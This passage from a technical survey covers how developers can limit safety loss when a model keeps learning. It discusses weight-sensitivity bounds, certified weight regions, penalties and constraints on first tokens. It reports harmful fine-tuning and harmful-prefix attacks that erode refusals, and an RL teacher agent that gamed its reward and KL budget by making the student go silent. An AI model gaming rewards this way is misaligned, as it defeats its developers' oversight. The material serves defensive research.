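The formula permits a change of up to about 0.0032, and the answer first flipped at 0.0914, nearly 30 times that limit. The limit was conservative here, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe, because a gradient gives the sensitivity at only one point. A guarantee needs a $K$ that holds everywhere between the old weights and the new ones.

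By the same arithmetic, a small interval per weight still leaves a large model considerable room to change. If each of 8 billion weights may move by 0.001, together they can move a distance of $\sqrt{8 \times 10^9} \times 0.001 \approx 89$. Protecting a margin of 1 point over that distance would require a $K$ below 0.008. The estimated $K$ for ResNet18, a different kind of network, was about 70,000 times larger than that.

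### The smallest change that alters an answer

Instead of asking how far the output can move, Evans and Tanner also ask for the smallest weight change that produces a chosen output. For a change to a single layer, the answer is exact under certain assumptions. Let $R$ hold the vectors entering that layer, one column per input, and let $M$ hold the changes needed in the layer's output for the later layers to produce the chosen result. The smallest change that achieves this is

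$$\Delta W^* = M R^{\dagger},$$

where $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. With one input $z$ and one required change $m$, the formula becomes $m z^\top / \|z\|^2$, which has size $\|m\|/\|z\|$. The same kind of rank-1 matrix described how retrieved records act like a change of weights.

The theory assumes that one can work backward through the later layers from the chosen output to $M$. ReLU can break this assumption because it discards negative numbers. Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer classifier with an invertible variant of ReLU. They tried to flip one answer by training a single layer, with three strengths of penalty on the size of the change. Of the 15 attempts, the seven that succeeded all used a change larger than the theoretical minimum, and the eight that failed all used a smaller one. In the closest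 case, the minimum was 0.104 and a change of 0.110 flipped the answer.

The smallest weight change that altered the answer was 0.421 in the first layer but only 0.104 in the fourth, so a single distance limit for all layers would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

The formula also implies that limiting an update to low rank does not exclude small, targeted changes. If the developer alters the answers to some inputs and keeps all the other tested answers exactly the same, the smallest weight change has a rank no higher than the number of altered inputs, so altering one answer needs only rank 1. If the vectors entering the layer lie close to a few shared directions, the smallest weight change is close to low-rank even when many answers change.

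Evans and Tanner also prove that making more layers writable never increases the total change needed to alter an answer. In a ten-layer network, the change needed shrank as they unfroze more layers. Freezing layers can therefore only increase the total change needed to cause a given harm, but this helps only if that change is also limited.

### Where the calculation is usable

In small networks, training can keep the bound low enough to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with an input-sensitivity bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound lost less accuracy when an attacker altered the images. They also trained a two-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 2 that predicted Shakespeare's text better than a larger baseline, though they caution that the baseline may not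 have been well tuned.

The last layer of a large model is the other good case. With everything below it frozen, the vector $z$ that enters it never changes for a given text, and errors have no later layers to grow in. When no weight in the last layer moves by more than $\epsilon$, each score changes by at most $\epsilon\|z\|_1$. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, therefore bound the loss of margin by

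$$2\,\epsilon\,\|z\|_1.$$

An update can reach this bound by moving each weight for one answer in its worst direction and the matching weight for the other answer in the opposite direction. If every $z$ has 4,096 entries, normalized to a root-mean-square size of 1, then $\|z\|_1$ is at most 4,096 for any text. An answer that leads by 2 points therefore stays ahead as long as $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00024.

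A margin guarantees only that the most likely next token stays the same, but the nightly assistant samples its replies, and harmful replies are rare. The developer can instead limit how much the scores change. If no score moves by more than $c$ on any text, no token's probability can grow by more than a factor of $e^{2c}$, and a reply of $T$ tokens can become at most $e^{2cT}$ times as likely. For replies of up to 200 tokens, $c = 0.01$ would allow the harmful-output rate to grow by a factor of up to 55. Keeping the factor at 2 requires $c \le 0.0017$, which limits each weight of the last layer to a change of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. This guarantees a limit on harmful output but leaves the model almost no room to learn.

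For updates deeper in a large model, researchers fall back on measurement. *FragileFlow* (2026) calls the bound built from layer norms "explicit but conservative" and offers a local alternative:

$$|s_{w+u}(x) - s_w(x)| \le \|\nabla_w s_w(x)\|\,\|u\| + \frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2,$$

where $s$ is one score, $\nabla_w s_w(x)$ is its gradient and $H$ limits how quickly the gradient changes along the way. The gradient is cheap to compute. Nobody knows a useful $H$ for a large transformer, and dropping that term gives an estimate instead of a bound.

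Evans and Tanner applied a similar approximation to Phi-2, a language model whose large matrices have rank 2,560. By this estimate, compressing the matrices to a rank of about 1,900 would not change the outputs on the texts they checked, while the more cautious margin formula gave a limit of about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate. It can show a developer which layers to limit most tightly. In Phi-2, for example, the later layers were more sensitive. It gives no assurance about requests outside the texts they checked.

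## Certifying a region of weights and projecting updates into it

A developer can choose a set of weight values around the reference model and prove that every one of them satisfies the safety specification, instead of computing one sensitivity number for the whole network. Online learning may then move the weights anywhere inside this certified region, and the developer projects any update that lands outside back into it. *Provably Safe Model Updates* develops the method in full and calls the region a "locally invariant domain".

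### What the region guarantees

Let $\phi(w, x, y)$ score the failure of a model with weights $w$ on a request $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. In the simplest case the score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average is a failure rate. A connected set $T$ of weight values that contains the reference weights $w_0$ is a certified region if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(w,x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad\text{for every } w \in T,$$

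where $P$ is the stated distribution of requests and $\delta$ is the highest tolerable average.

If the updated weights lie in $T$, the model meets the specification, regardless of which algorithm trained them or whether the ratings were honest, mislabeled or hostile. One proof also covers any number of updates, so the developer of the nightly assistant would not need a new proof every night.

The reference model must also meet the specification, because it lies in $T$. A region that contains only $w_0$ is valid but allows no learning, so the developer wants the largest region that a proof can cover. Searching over every possible shape is intractable, so the usual compromise is a box, which gives each weight its own interval $w_{0,i} \pm \alpha_i$.

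### Checking a whole box at once

A box contains infinitely many models, so no one can test them one at a time. Interval bound propagation covers them all in a single pass through the network:

1. Start with the request, whose numbers are fixed.
2. At each layer, compute the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, given the intervals of its weights and its inputs.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of each interval. This works for any activation function that never decreases.
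4. At the output, take the lowest score for the correct answer and the highest score for every other answer, and compute $\phi$ from this worst combination.

The result, $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$, is never lower than the true worst case in the box. Computing it takes at most four times as long as an ordinary pass.

Consider a network with two weights whose output is $w_2 \cdot \max(0, w_1 x)$. Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, so the output is 2, and suppose the specification requires at least 1.5. With the same half-width $a$ for both weights, the lowest output in the box is $(1-a)(2-a)$:

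| Half-width | Range of $w_1$ | Range of $w_2$ | Lowest output | At least 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.31 | No |

Setting $(1-a)(2-a) = 1.5$ gives the largest equal half-width, $a = (3-\sqrt{7})/2 \approx 0.177$.

### Searching for the largest box

The two half-widths don't have to be equal. If $w_1$ may move by 0.134 and $w_2$ by 0.268, the lowest output is still 1.5 and the box has 14% more area. A network with many weights needs an automatic search for such trade-offs. The paper's search solves

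$$\max_{\alpha}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \text{size}(\alpha) + \lambda\left(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of breaking the specification. This is a primal-dual method, which means that it adjusts the box and the price in turn. When the average in the formula exceeds $\delta$, the price rises and the next steps shrink the box. When there is slack, the price falls and the box grows. (The update rules printed in the paper have the opposite signs, which would suit the negative of this formula.)

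Accuracy changes in jumps as the weights change, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. The search instead uses soft accuracy, the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The last box it reaches may not meet the specification, so the developer runs interval bound propagation on that box once more, using accuracy itself. The guarantee depends only on this final check, so a flawed search can leave the model less room to learn but can't cause an unsafe box to be certified.

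A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task came from early steps. Later steps seemed to widen the intervals of weights that hardly mattered and leave almost no room for the weights that mattered most. The method therefore saves boxes along the way and certifies each one.

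### Projecting an update

Projection onto a box is simple. Each weight that has left its interval goes back to the nearer end:

$$w_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(w_i,\; w_{0,i}-\alpha_i),\; w_{0,i}+\alpha_i\big).$$

In the two-weight example with half-widths of 0.177, suppose a training update would set $w_1 = 0.6$ and $w_2 = 2.2$, giving an output of 1.32. Projection changes the weights to 0.823 and 2.177, which raises the output to 1.79. Projection also changes weights of 1.3 and 1.7 because they lie outside the box, even though their output of 2.21 is well above the requirement.

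In-cell learning also keeps weights inside intervals, but the storage format determines those intervals, and nobody had checked how models inside them behave. Certifying a region means checking this before online learning starts.

Projecting after every training step, instead of once at the end, allows training to optimize the model within the box. If the developer has saved several boxes, they can project onto the closest one or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

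Regulation gives some developers a reason to want a safety guarantee before an update exists. According to *Provably Safe Model Updates*, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned model updates only if the developer can show in advance that they are safe.

### InterContiNet, the predecessor

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which also keeps each weight in an interval and uses interval bound propagation. It first trains the centers of the intervals on a task. It then freezes the centers, starts from wide intervals and shrinks them until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the training accuracy. In one experiment, the model reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task, so setting the fraction to 95% guaranteed that its accuracy on that task would never fall below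 about 90.5%.

The size of the final intervals is a by-product of this shrinking, whereas the later method maximizes it. InterContiNet computes its guarantee on the training examples without correcting for sampling error. It can't handle batch normalization, a common layer that rescales values using running averages, because nobody can predict what those averages will be after future training.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested it on Split-MNIST, which divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and teaches a network one pair after another. In the easiest version, the network is told which pair an image belongs to. In the second version it only has to say whether the digit is odd or even, and in the hardest it has to name the digit. The table shows average accuracy over all five pairs at the end. EWC, a method that penalizes changes to important weights, and LwF, which penalizes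 changes in the old outputs, give no guarantee:

| | Pair known | Odd or even | Name the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all pairs at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the guarantee was very weak. The chosen fraction was 0.1, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10%, even though in two of the three versions the network chose between only two answers, where guessing is right half the time. The network's measured accuracy was much higher, at 69% to 73%.

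### What the later method achieved

On Split-MNIST, the method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* matched its competitors in naming digits and retained the first pair of digits better in the odd-or-even version. Average accuracy still fell for every method in both of the harder versions as pairs accumulated. InterContiNet's intervals tended to collapse. On a two-task run, the new method took 43 seconds, including 13 for the search. InterContiNet took 70 seconds, including 52 for its intervals, and unprotected training took 16.

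The certified box could limit how well the network learned a new task. When the network had to name digits after learning a second pair, its accuracy on that pair was 20% with an ordinary box. Keeping the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair fixed during the search for a box raised this to 39%. Accuracy reached 73% when a small sample from the second pair was available in advance, because the search could then widen the intervals of the weights that the new task needed. This sample affects only which box the search finds, so the certificate for the old task is as strong as before. To get the same benefit, the developer of an assistant that learns from users would have to guess what future ratings will teach.

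For CIFAR-10, the researchers first trained an 18-layer image network on one task and then adapted only its final classifier. In the easier of the two versions without task labels, the method was consistently more accurate than competing methods, though its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy they achieved. Every method failed on the harder version.

The largest models tested were text-embedding language models from five companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers froze these models and trained one linear layer on top to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset. They certified a box for that layer's weights, then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep much of its accuracy on Jigsaw. Keeping updates inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data. In a similar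 test, they adapted a sentiment classifier for English reviews to other languages, with results close to those of EWC and occasionally better.

A single linear layer is the easiest to certify. As in the earlier calculation for a model's last layer, the input is fixed, so the bound for one text is exact. The bound on the average over texts is still somewhat loose, because the calculation uses the worst weights for each text separately, and the weights that are worst for one text may be harmless for another.

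### Why early layers end up nearly frozen

In deeper networks, interval bound propagation overestimates how far the output can move. If a layer has weights $W$ with half-widths $A$, and its inputs have midpoints $\bar z$ and half-widths $r$, then its outputs have half-widths

$$r' = |W|\,r + A\,|\bar z| + A\,r.$$

Because of the absolute values in $|W|$, errors add up and never cancel. Suppose each neuron has 400 inputs, with weights of $+0.05$ and $-0.05$. Input intervals of half-width 1 then produce output intervals of half-width $400 \times 0.05 = 20$. Independent random input errors of magnitude 1 would mostly cancel, leaving a typical output error of about 1.

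Interval bound propagation also doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons copy the same value between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range from $-0.2$ to 0.2.

In a five-layer network with these weights, and ignoring ReLU, an error from the first layer grows 20-fold in each of the four later layers, or 160,000-fold in total, while an error from the last layer doesn't grow. To have the same effect on the computed bound, a first-layer interval must therefore be about 160,000 times narrower than a last-layer one. This is why the search allows almost all of the change in the last layers. *Provably Safe Model Updates* warns that in deep enough networks the early layers are effectively frozen. Unlike in the freezing experiments on refusal, the upper layers here can change only within intervals that the certificate covers.

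CROWN, one of the tighter methods, tracks linear relations between neurons instead of just intervals, which takes more computation. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends CROWN to weights that vary within intervals. It has to handle intervals that include both positive and negative values, because the sign of a weight determines whether to use an upper or a lower linear bound. *InTAct* (2025) addresses the problem of depth differently, by penalizing how far each layer's output can drift over the range of inputs the layer has already received, though limiting one layer's drift doesn't by itself limit the final output.

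### How many examples a certificate needs

The specification concerns an average over all requests from $P$, but the developer can only test a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. For scores between 0 and 1, $N$ independent examples and a failure probability $\beta$, the certificate must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T, x_i, y_i) \;\le\; \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

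With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the term on the right is $\sqrt{4.605/20{,}000} \approx 0.015$. To certify a failure rate of 5%, the developer must measure a worst-case rate of at most 3.5% in the sample. Since $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ assumes the worst weights in the box for each example, this one calculation covers every possible update.

The term shrinks slowly. Reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 230 million examples, or 230 days of traffic for the nightly assistant. Even then, the term would be a hundred times the assistant's reference rate of one harmful reply per million.

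For yes-or-no failures, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limit is much better at low rates. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses it to certify language models' calls to outside tools. If none of $N$ examples fails, the limit at 99% confidence is about $4.6/N$, so 46,000 examples without a failure certify a failure rate of at most about 0.0001. For a certified region, an example counts as having no failure only if interval bound propagation shows that no weights in the box could fail on it.

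### Separate examples for choosing and certifying

The examples used to certify the box have to be separate from those used to choose it. The search widens the box until the examples it uses barely pass, so they are no longer a fair sample. In the two-weight network, 0.177 is the largest half-width that works for $x = 1$. For a request with $x = 0.95$, the worst weights in the same box give only 1.425, which is below the required 1.5.

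*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) states that choosing a fitted model after seeing the test examples invalidates the proof, unless a further bound covers that choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this principle by using one part of its data to select a candidate model and the rest to test it. If the test can't confirm that the candidate is safe, the algorithm returns no model.

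*Provably Safe Model Updates* specifies an evaluation set held out from training, yet its algorithm for Split-MNIST and Split-CIFAR computes each box from the same sample that trained the model. As written, the algorithm produces certificates that are sound for that sample, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't extend them to new images.

A developer who wants the stronger guarantee needs three separate samples: one to train the reference model, one to search for boxes and one to certify them. If the certificate fails, searching again until a box passes on the same certifying sample brings back the problem that separate samples avoid. The developer can certify several boxes with one sample by dividing the allowed failure probability among them. The search in the hate-speech experiments ran for 700 steps and saved a box every 20 steps, giving 35 boxes. Certifying all of them with 10,000 examples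 at a joint confidence of 99% would raise the sampling term from 0.015 for a single box to 0.020.

### Several tasks

After a model learns a new task worth protecting, the developer can certify a second region for that task and keep later updates inside both regions. With regions $T_1, \dots, T_k$ for $k$ tasks, the allowed set is the intersection $T_1 \cap \dots \cap T_k$. Wołczyk and colleagues note that finding this intersection is NP-hard for arbitrary shapes. For boxes, the developer takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each weight. If $w_1$ may lie between 0.823 and 1.177 for the first task and between 1.0 and 1.2 for the second, it may lie between 1.0 and 1.177 for both.

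Each new region can only reduce the room to learn. InterContiNet could still learn after 20 tasks on a 100-class photo dataset, but Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious dataset could in theory leave no room. An attacker who can't make the model break its certificate might still stop it from learning.

The chance that at least one certificate is wrong also grows with the number of certificates. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives the $t$-th certificate a failure probability of $6\beta/(\pi^2 t^2)$, so the total never exceeds $\beta$. With 10,000 fresh examples each time and $\beta = 0.01$, the sampling term for the 365th certificate is 0.029, less than twice the term for a single certificate.

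If the developer has kept data from earlier tasks, one search can cover all of them and center a new box on the current weights, which avoids the shrinking. With 15,000 stored examples, the method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* outperformed a standard replay method at identifying digits. But each new search drew only 200 examples per task, and a certificate based on that few would have a sampling term of 0.107 at 99% confidence.

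### What the certificate covers

The certificate limits the average failure rate over $P$, which can be low even if the model fails on every request of a rare kind. Suppose one in 10,000 of the nightly assistant's requests, or about 100 a day, seeks the specified kind of harm. A certified failure rate of 1% over all traffic would allow the assistant to answer all of them.

The developer can get a more useful certificate by restricting $P$ to harmful requests. The reference model gives about one harmful reply a day, so it fails on about 1% of these requests, or about 100 in a sample of 10,000. If no weights in the box raised that number, the exact binomial limit would be 1.26%, or about 1.3 harmful replies a day. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* similarly certifies separate parts of its data and pools those that are too rare to certify alone.

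No one has produced such a certificate for a chatbot. The certified models are small networks and classifiers built on frozen language models, and they choose one answer from a short list. A chatbot samples hundreds of tokens in turn, and its interval bounds would have to stay tight through dozens of layers. A realistic use for the nightly assistant today would be a harm filter that trains one layer on top of a frozen language model.

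*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) checks every listed case instead of using the average. Its agents move through small grid worlds, where a rule marks each action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The certificate requires the agent's most probable action to be safe in every state that has an unsafe action. If $M$ actions are safe, it is enough for their combined probability to exceed $M/(M+1)$, because at least one of them is then more likely than any unsafe action.

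In the Frozen Lake environment, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and the second task moves the holes. These are averages over ten runs after training on the second task:

| | Old lake: critical states with a safe choice | Old lake: episodes without a fall | New lake: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

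On a larger, eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new lake. In a second environment, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, every critical state stayed safe, but the agent's score on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate covered only the specified property, so the agent could still forget other things it had learned.

This guarantee holds only for a finite list of states and for an agent that always takes its most probable action. With two safe actions, the condition still allows an agent that samples its actions to choose an unsafe one almost a third of the time. The rule accounts only for harm one step ahead, but an agent that sends emails or runs scripts can cause harm many steps later. The certificate applies to the old lake, so it doesn't protect the agent from the holes in the new one.

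## Penalties and trust regions around a reference model

For a whole chatbot, developers rely on softer limits, which penalize learning for moving the model away from its reference version. *Provably Safe Model Updates* classes such regularization as heuristic, because it can reduce forgetting but cannot certify that the updated model still meets its specification. These limits take little compute and work with any network that gradient descent can train. They differ in what they keep from changing, and in whether a strong enough training signal from the data can override them.

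### Holding the weights still

The simplest penalty adds the squared distance from the starting weights to the training loss:

$$\min_w\; L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w - w_0\|^2.$$

A quadratic penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ acts like a spring. If the data pushes the weights with a constant force $g$, they stop at a distance of $g/\lambda$ from $w_0$, and doubling the force doubles the distance.

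Lisa, a defense from 2024, combines a distance penalty with alternating rounds of training on safety examples and on the user's data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested Lisa on Gemma-3-4B with 1,000 training examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model trained with Lisa gave unsafe replies to 13.1% of harmful requests, compared with 34.9% after plain fine-tuning. When 25% were harmful, the figures were 44.5% and 53.8%, so more than half of the protection was gone.

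The same method can also constrain a model too much. On Llama-2-7B, Kim and colleagues found that Lisa cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 20.8% to 10.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 41.2% to 14.4%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Lisa hardly changed the jailbreak rate (from 3.6% to 4.2%), and accuracy rose slightly.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own spring:

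$$\min_w\; L_{\text{task}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_{0,i})^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the reference model gives to its own outputs, measured on old data. Weights that hardly affect those outputs can move almost freely.

A serious weakness of this measure of importance is that the more reliably a model refuses, the less EWC protects its refusals. Suppose one weight $w$ sets the probability of refusing a harmful request at $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its importance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a model that refuses half the time but only 0.0001 for one that refuses 99.99% of the time. EWC therefore applies the same penalty to moving the second model's weight by 5 as to moving the first model's by 0.1. Lowering the second model's weight by 5 raises the share of harmful requests it answers from 1 in 10,000 to 146 in 10,000.

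### Holding the outputs still

Distillation penalizes changes in the outputs, so weights can move freely as long as the replies stay the same. A common form is

$$\min_w\; L_{\text{task}}(w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D_t$ is the current training data. The developer needs a copy of the reference model but no old data. The penalty says nothing directly about requests that $D_t$ lacks. At the rate assumed earlier for the nightly assistant, a training sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one that seeks the specified harm.

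Developers can choose the data to protect usefulness instead of safety. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after the first words of a harmful answer. To keep its other behavior, they also trained it on the original model's answers to harmless instructions, which they call a "utility anchor". Its win rate against a fixed rival model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

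Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores from a reward model, which developers fit to human ratings. It usually includes an output penalty with the two distributions in the other order:

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_w(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This order heavily penalizes giving replies that the reference model almost never gives, while the order in the distillation formula heavily penalizes no longer giving replies that the reference model often gives.

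### A penalty can be outweighed

The RLHF objective has an exact solution when the model is free to take any distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that reply higher than the alternatives. With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 1 point raises its frequency to 2.7%, an advantage of 5 points to 60%, and an advantage of 10 points to 99.6%. The strength $\beta$ therefore limits the change only relative to the size of the rewards, and an error in the reward model can be of any size.

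A constraint sets the limit in advance:

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \varepsilon.$$

With a KL limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ nats, the bad reply in the example can reach about 8%, whether its advantage is 1 point or 1,000. But a learner that maximizes reward will use the whole allowance even when the advantage is tiny. Developers can approximate the constraint with a penalty by measuring the KL divergence after each update and raising the penalty weight $\beta$ whenever the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$. The same approach can limit a measured harm instead of KL divergence.

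In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They first tried a constant KL penalty per token, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was "swamped and ignored". When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never started learning. They then designed a network that can't exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation.

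The agent stayed within its KL budget of 20 nats, but used much of it early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Staying silent then added almost no KL. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching 88.7% of the time. Lengthening the conversation on the same total budget lowered the average KL per token, yet the agent was silent at least as often. The total KL over a conversation is therefore more informative than the average per token.

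### A limit on each step and a limit on the total

Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), another reinforcement learning method, puts a hard limit on each update:

$$\max_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{w_t}(y \mid x)}\,A(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{w_t}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $w_t$ holds the current weights and $A$ measures how much better a reply scored than the current model's average. The ratio lets replies from the current model stand in for replies from the next one, which is reliable only while the two are similar. Each update has three steps:

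1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the objective, and the matrix $F$ that describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.
2. Propose the step $\sqrt{2\delta / (g^\top F^{-1} g)}\; F^{-1} g$, which would use up the limit if the approximation were exact.
3. Measure the actual KL divergence and the objective. If the first is too high or the second has not improved, shorten the step and try again.

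TRPO keeps each version close to the one before it, but not necessarily close to the reference model. Suppose the nightly assistant's weights move a distance of 0.01 each night. After a year of steps in the same direction, they are $365 \times 0.01 = 3.65$ from where they started. If the steps point in random directions, the typical distance is $\sqrt{365} \times 0.01 \approx 0.19$.

Changes allowed by a per-step limit on outputs add up even faster. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so $n$ aligned steps of $\delta$ each add up to about $n^2\delta$, and random ones to about $n\delta$. A limit of one millionth of a nat per night would allow about 0.13 nats in a year of aligned steps. Noise in the ratings produces random steps, while a lasting preference among users or a persistent attacker produces aligned ones, so the more harmful sources of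 change also move the model farthest.

Penalties have the same weakness if the anchor moves. With a constant push $g$ and a spring-like penalty of strength $\lambda$, each night's training ends $g/\lambda$ from the anchor. If $g/\lambda = 0.01$ and the anchor is always $w_0$, the model is still 0.01 from $w_0$ after a year. If the anchor is the previous night's version, the model is 3.65 from $w_0$ by then. Descriptions of Lisa differ on which anchor it uses. *Safety Anchor* (2026) describes its penalty as limiting the distance to the safe model, while Yi and colleagues and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describe it as keeping successive versions close to each other. A developer who adopts Lisa for repeated updates should check which anchor the code uses.

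A cap on the total distance removes the ambiguity. If the developer projects the weights back whenever they are more than 0.5 from $w_0$, aligned steps of 0.01 reach the cap on night 50, while random steps typically take about 2,500 nights. Once the model reaches the cap, it can learn nothing more in that direction until the developer assesses a new version and makes it the reference.

### Stronger constraints on the first tokens

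Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they started the safety-trained version's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

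Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes those first tokens most, so their method protects them. For token $y_t$ at position $t$ of a training reply, let

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_w(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The method multiplies the ordinary training gradient at that position by

$$2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

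This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model makes the token more likely than the reference model does. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is 20 times as likely as in the reference model, the factor is about 0.005 at the second to fifth positions and 0.85 at later ones. The factor never becomes negative, so "constrained" fine-tuning is still a soft limit, despite its name.

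After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 4.6% of harmful requests with the constraint and 88.9% without it. On Gemma-1.1-7B the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The constraint reduced useful learning only slightly on most tasks, though Llama's accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Each cell below gives the task accuracy, then the share of harmful HarmBench requests that drew an unsafe reply. PACT is the paper's own method.

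| Task | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | First-token constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 56.6%, 7.0% | 81.7%, 94.5% | 56.0%, 80.0% | 80.9%, 29.5% |
| Sentiment | 87.2%, 7.0% | 95.9%, 95.0% | 92.3%, 45.5% | 92.8%, 20.5% |
| News topics | 83.2%, 7.0% | 89.9%, 95.0% | 89.3%, 45.5% | 89.1%, 13.5% |

On mathematics, the model trained with the constraint learned nothing useful and became much less safe. The harmful dataset was also five times as large as in the original attack, which may explain part of the difference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that constraining the first tokens is insufficient, and notes that an attack using only benign data still succeeds against this constraint.

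PACT constrains particular tokens instead of positions. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, they penalized the KL divergence from the reference model on those tokens only.

Their tests show that the context in which a developer measures closeness to the reference model can matter more than the choice of tokens. On the news task, a model trained with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave unsafe replies to 73.0% of harmful requests. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens and weighting them by importance lowered this to 51.5%. Changing the reference model's input helped most. In a harmful training example, that input includes the harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer. This can make the reference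 model less likely to refuse at the next token, so its prediction is a poor anchor in those cases. Mixing in predictions made without the request lowered the unsafe share to 10.5%.

### Removing the conflicting part of the gradient

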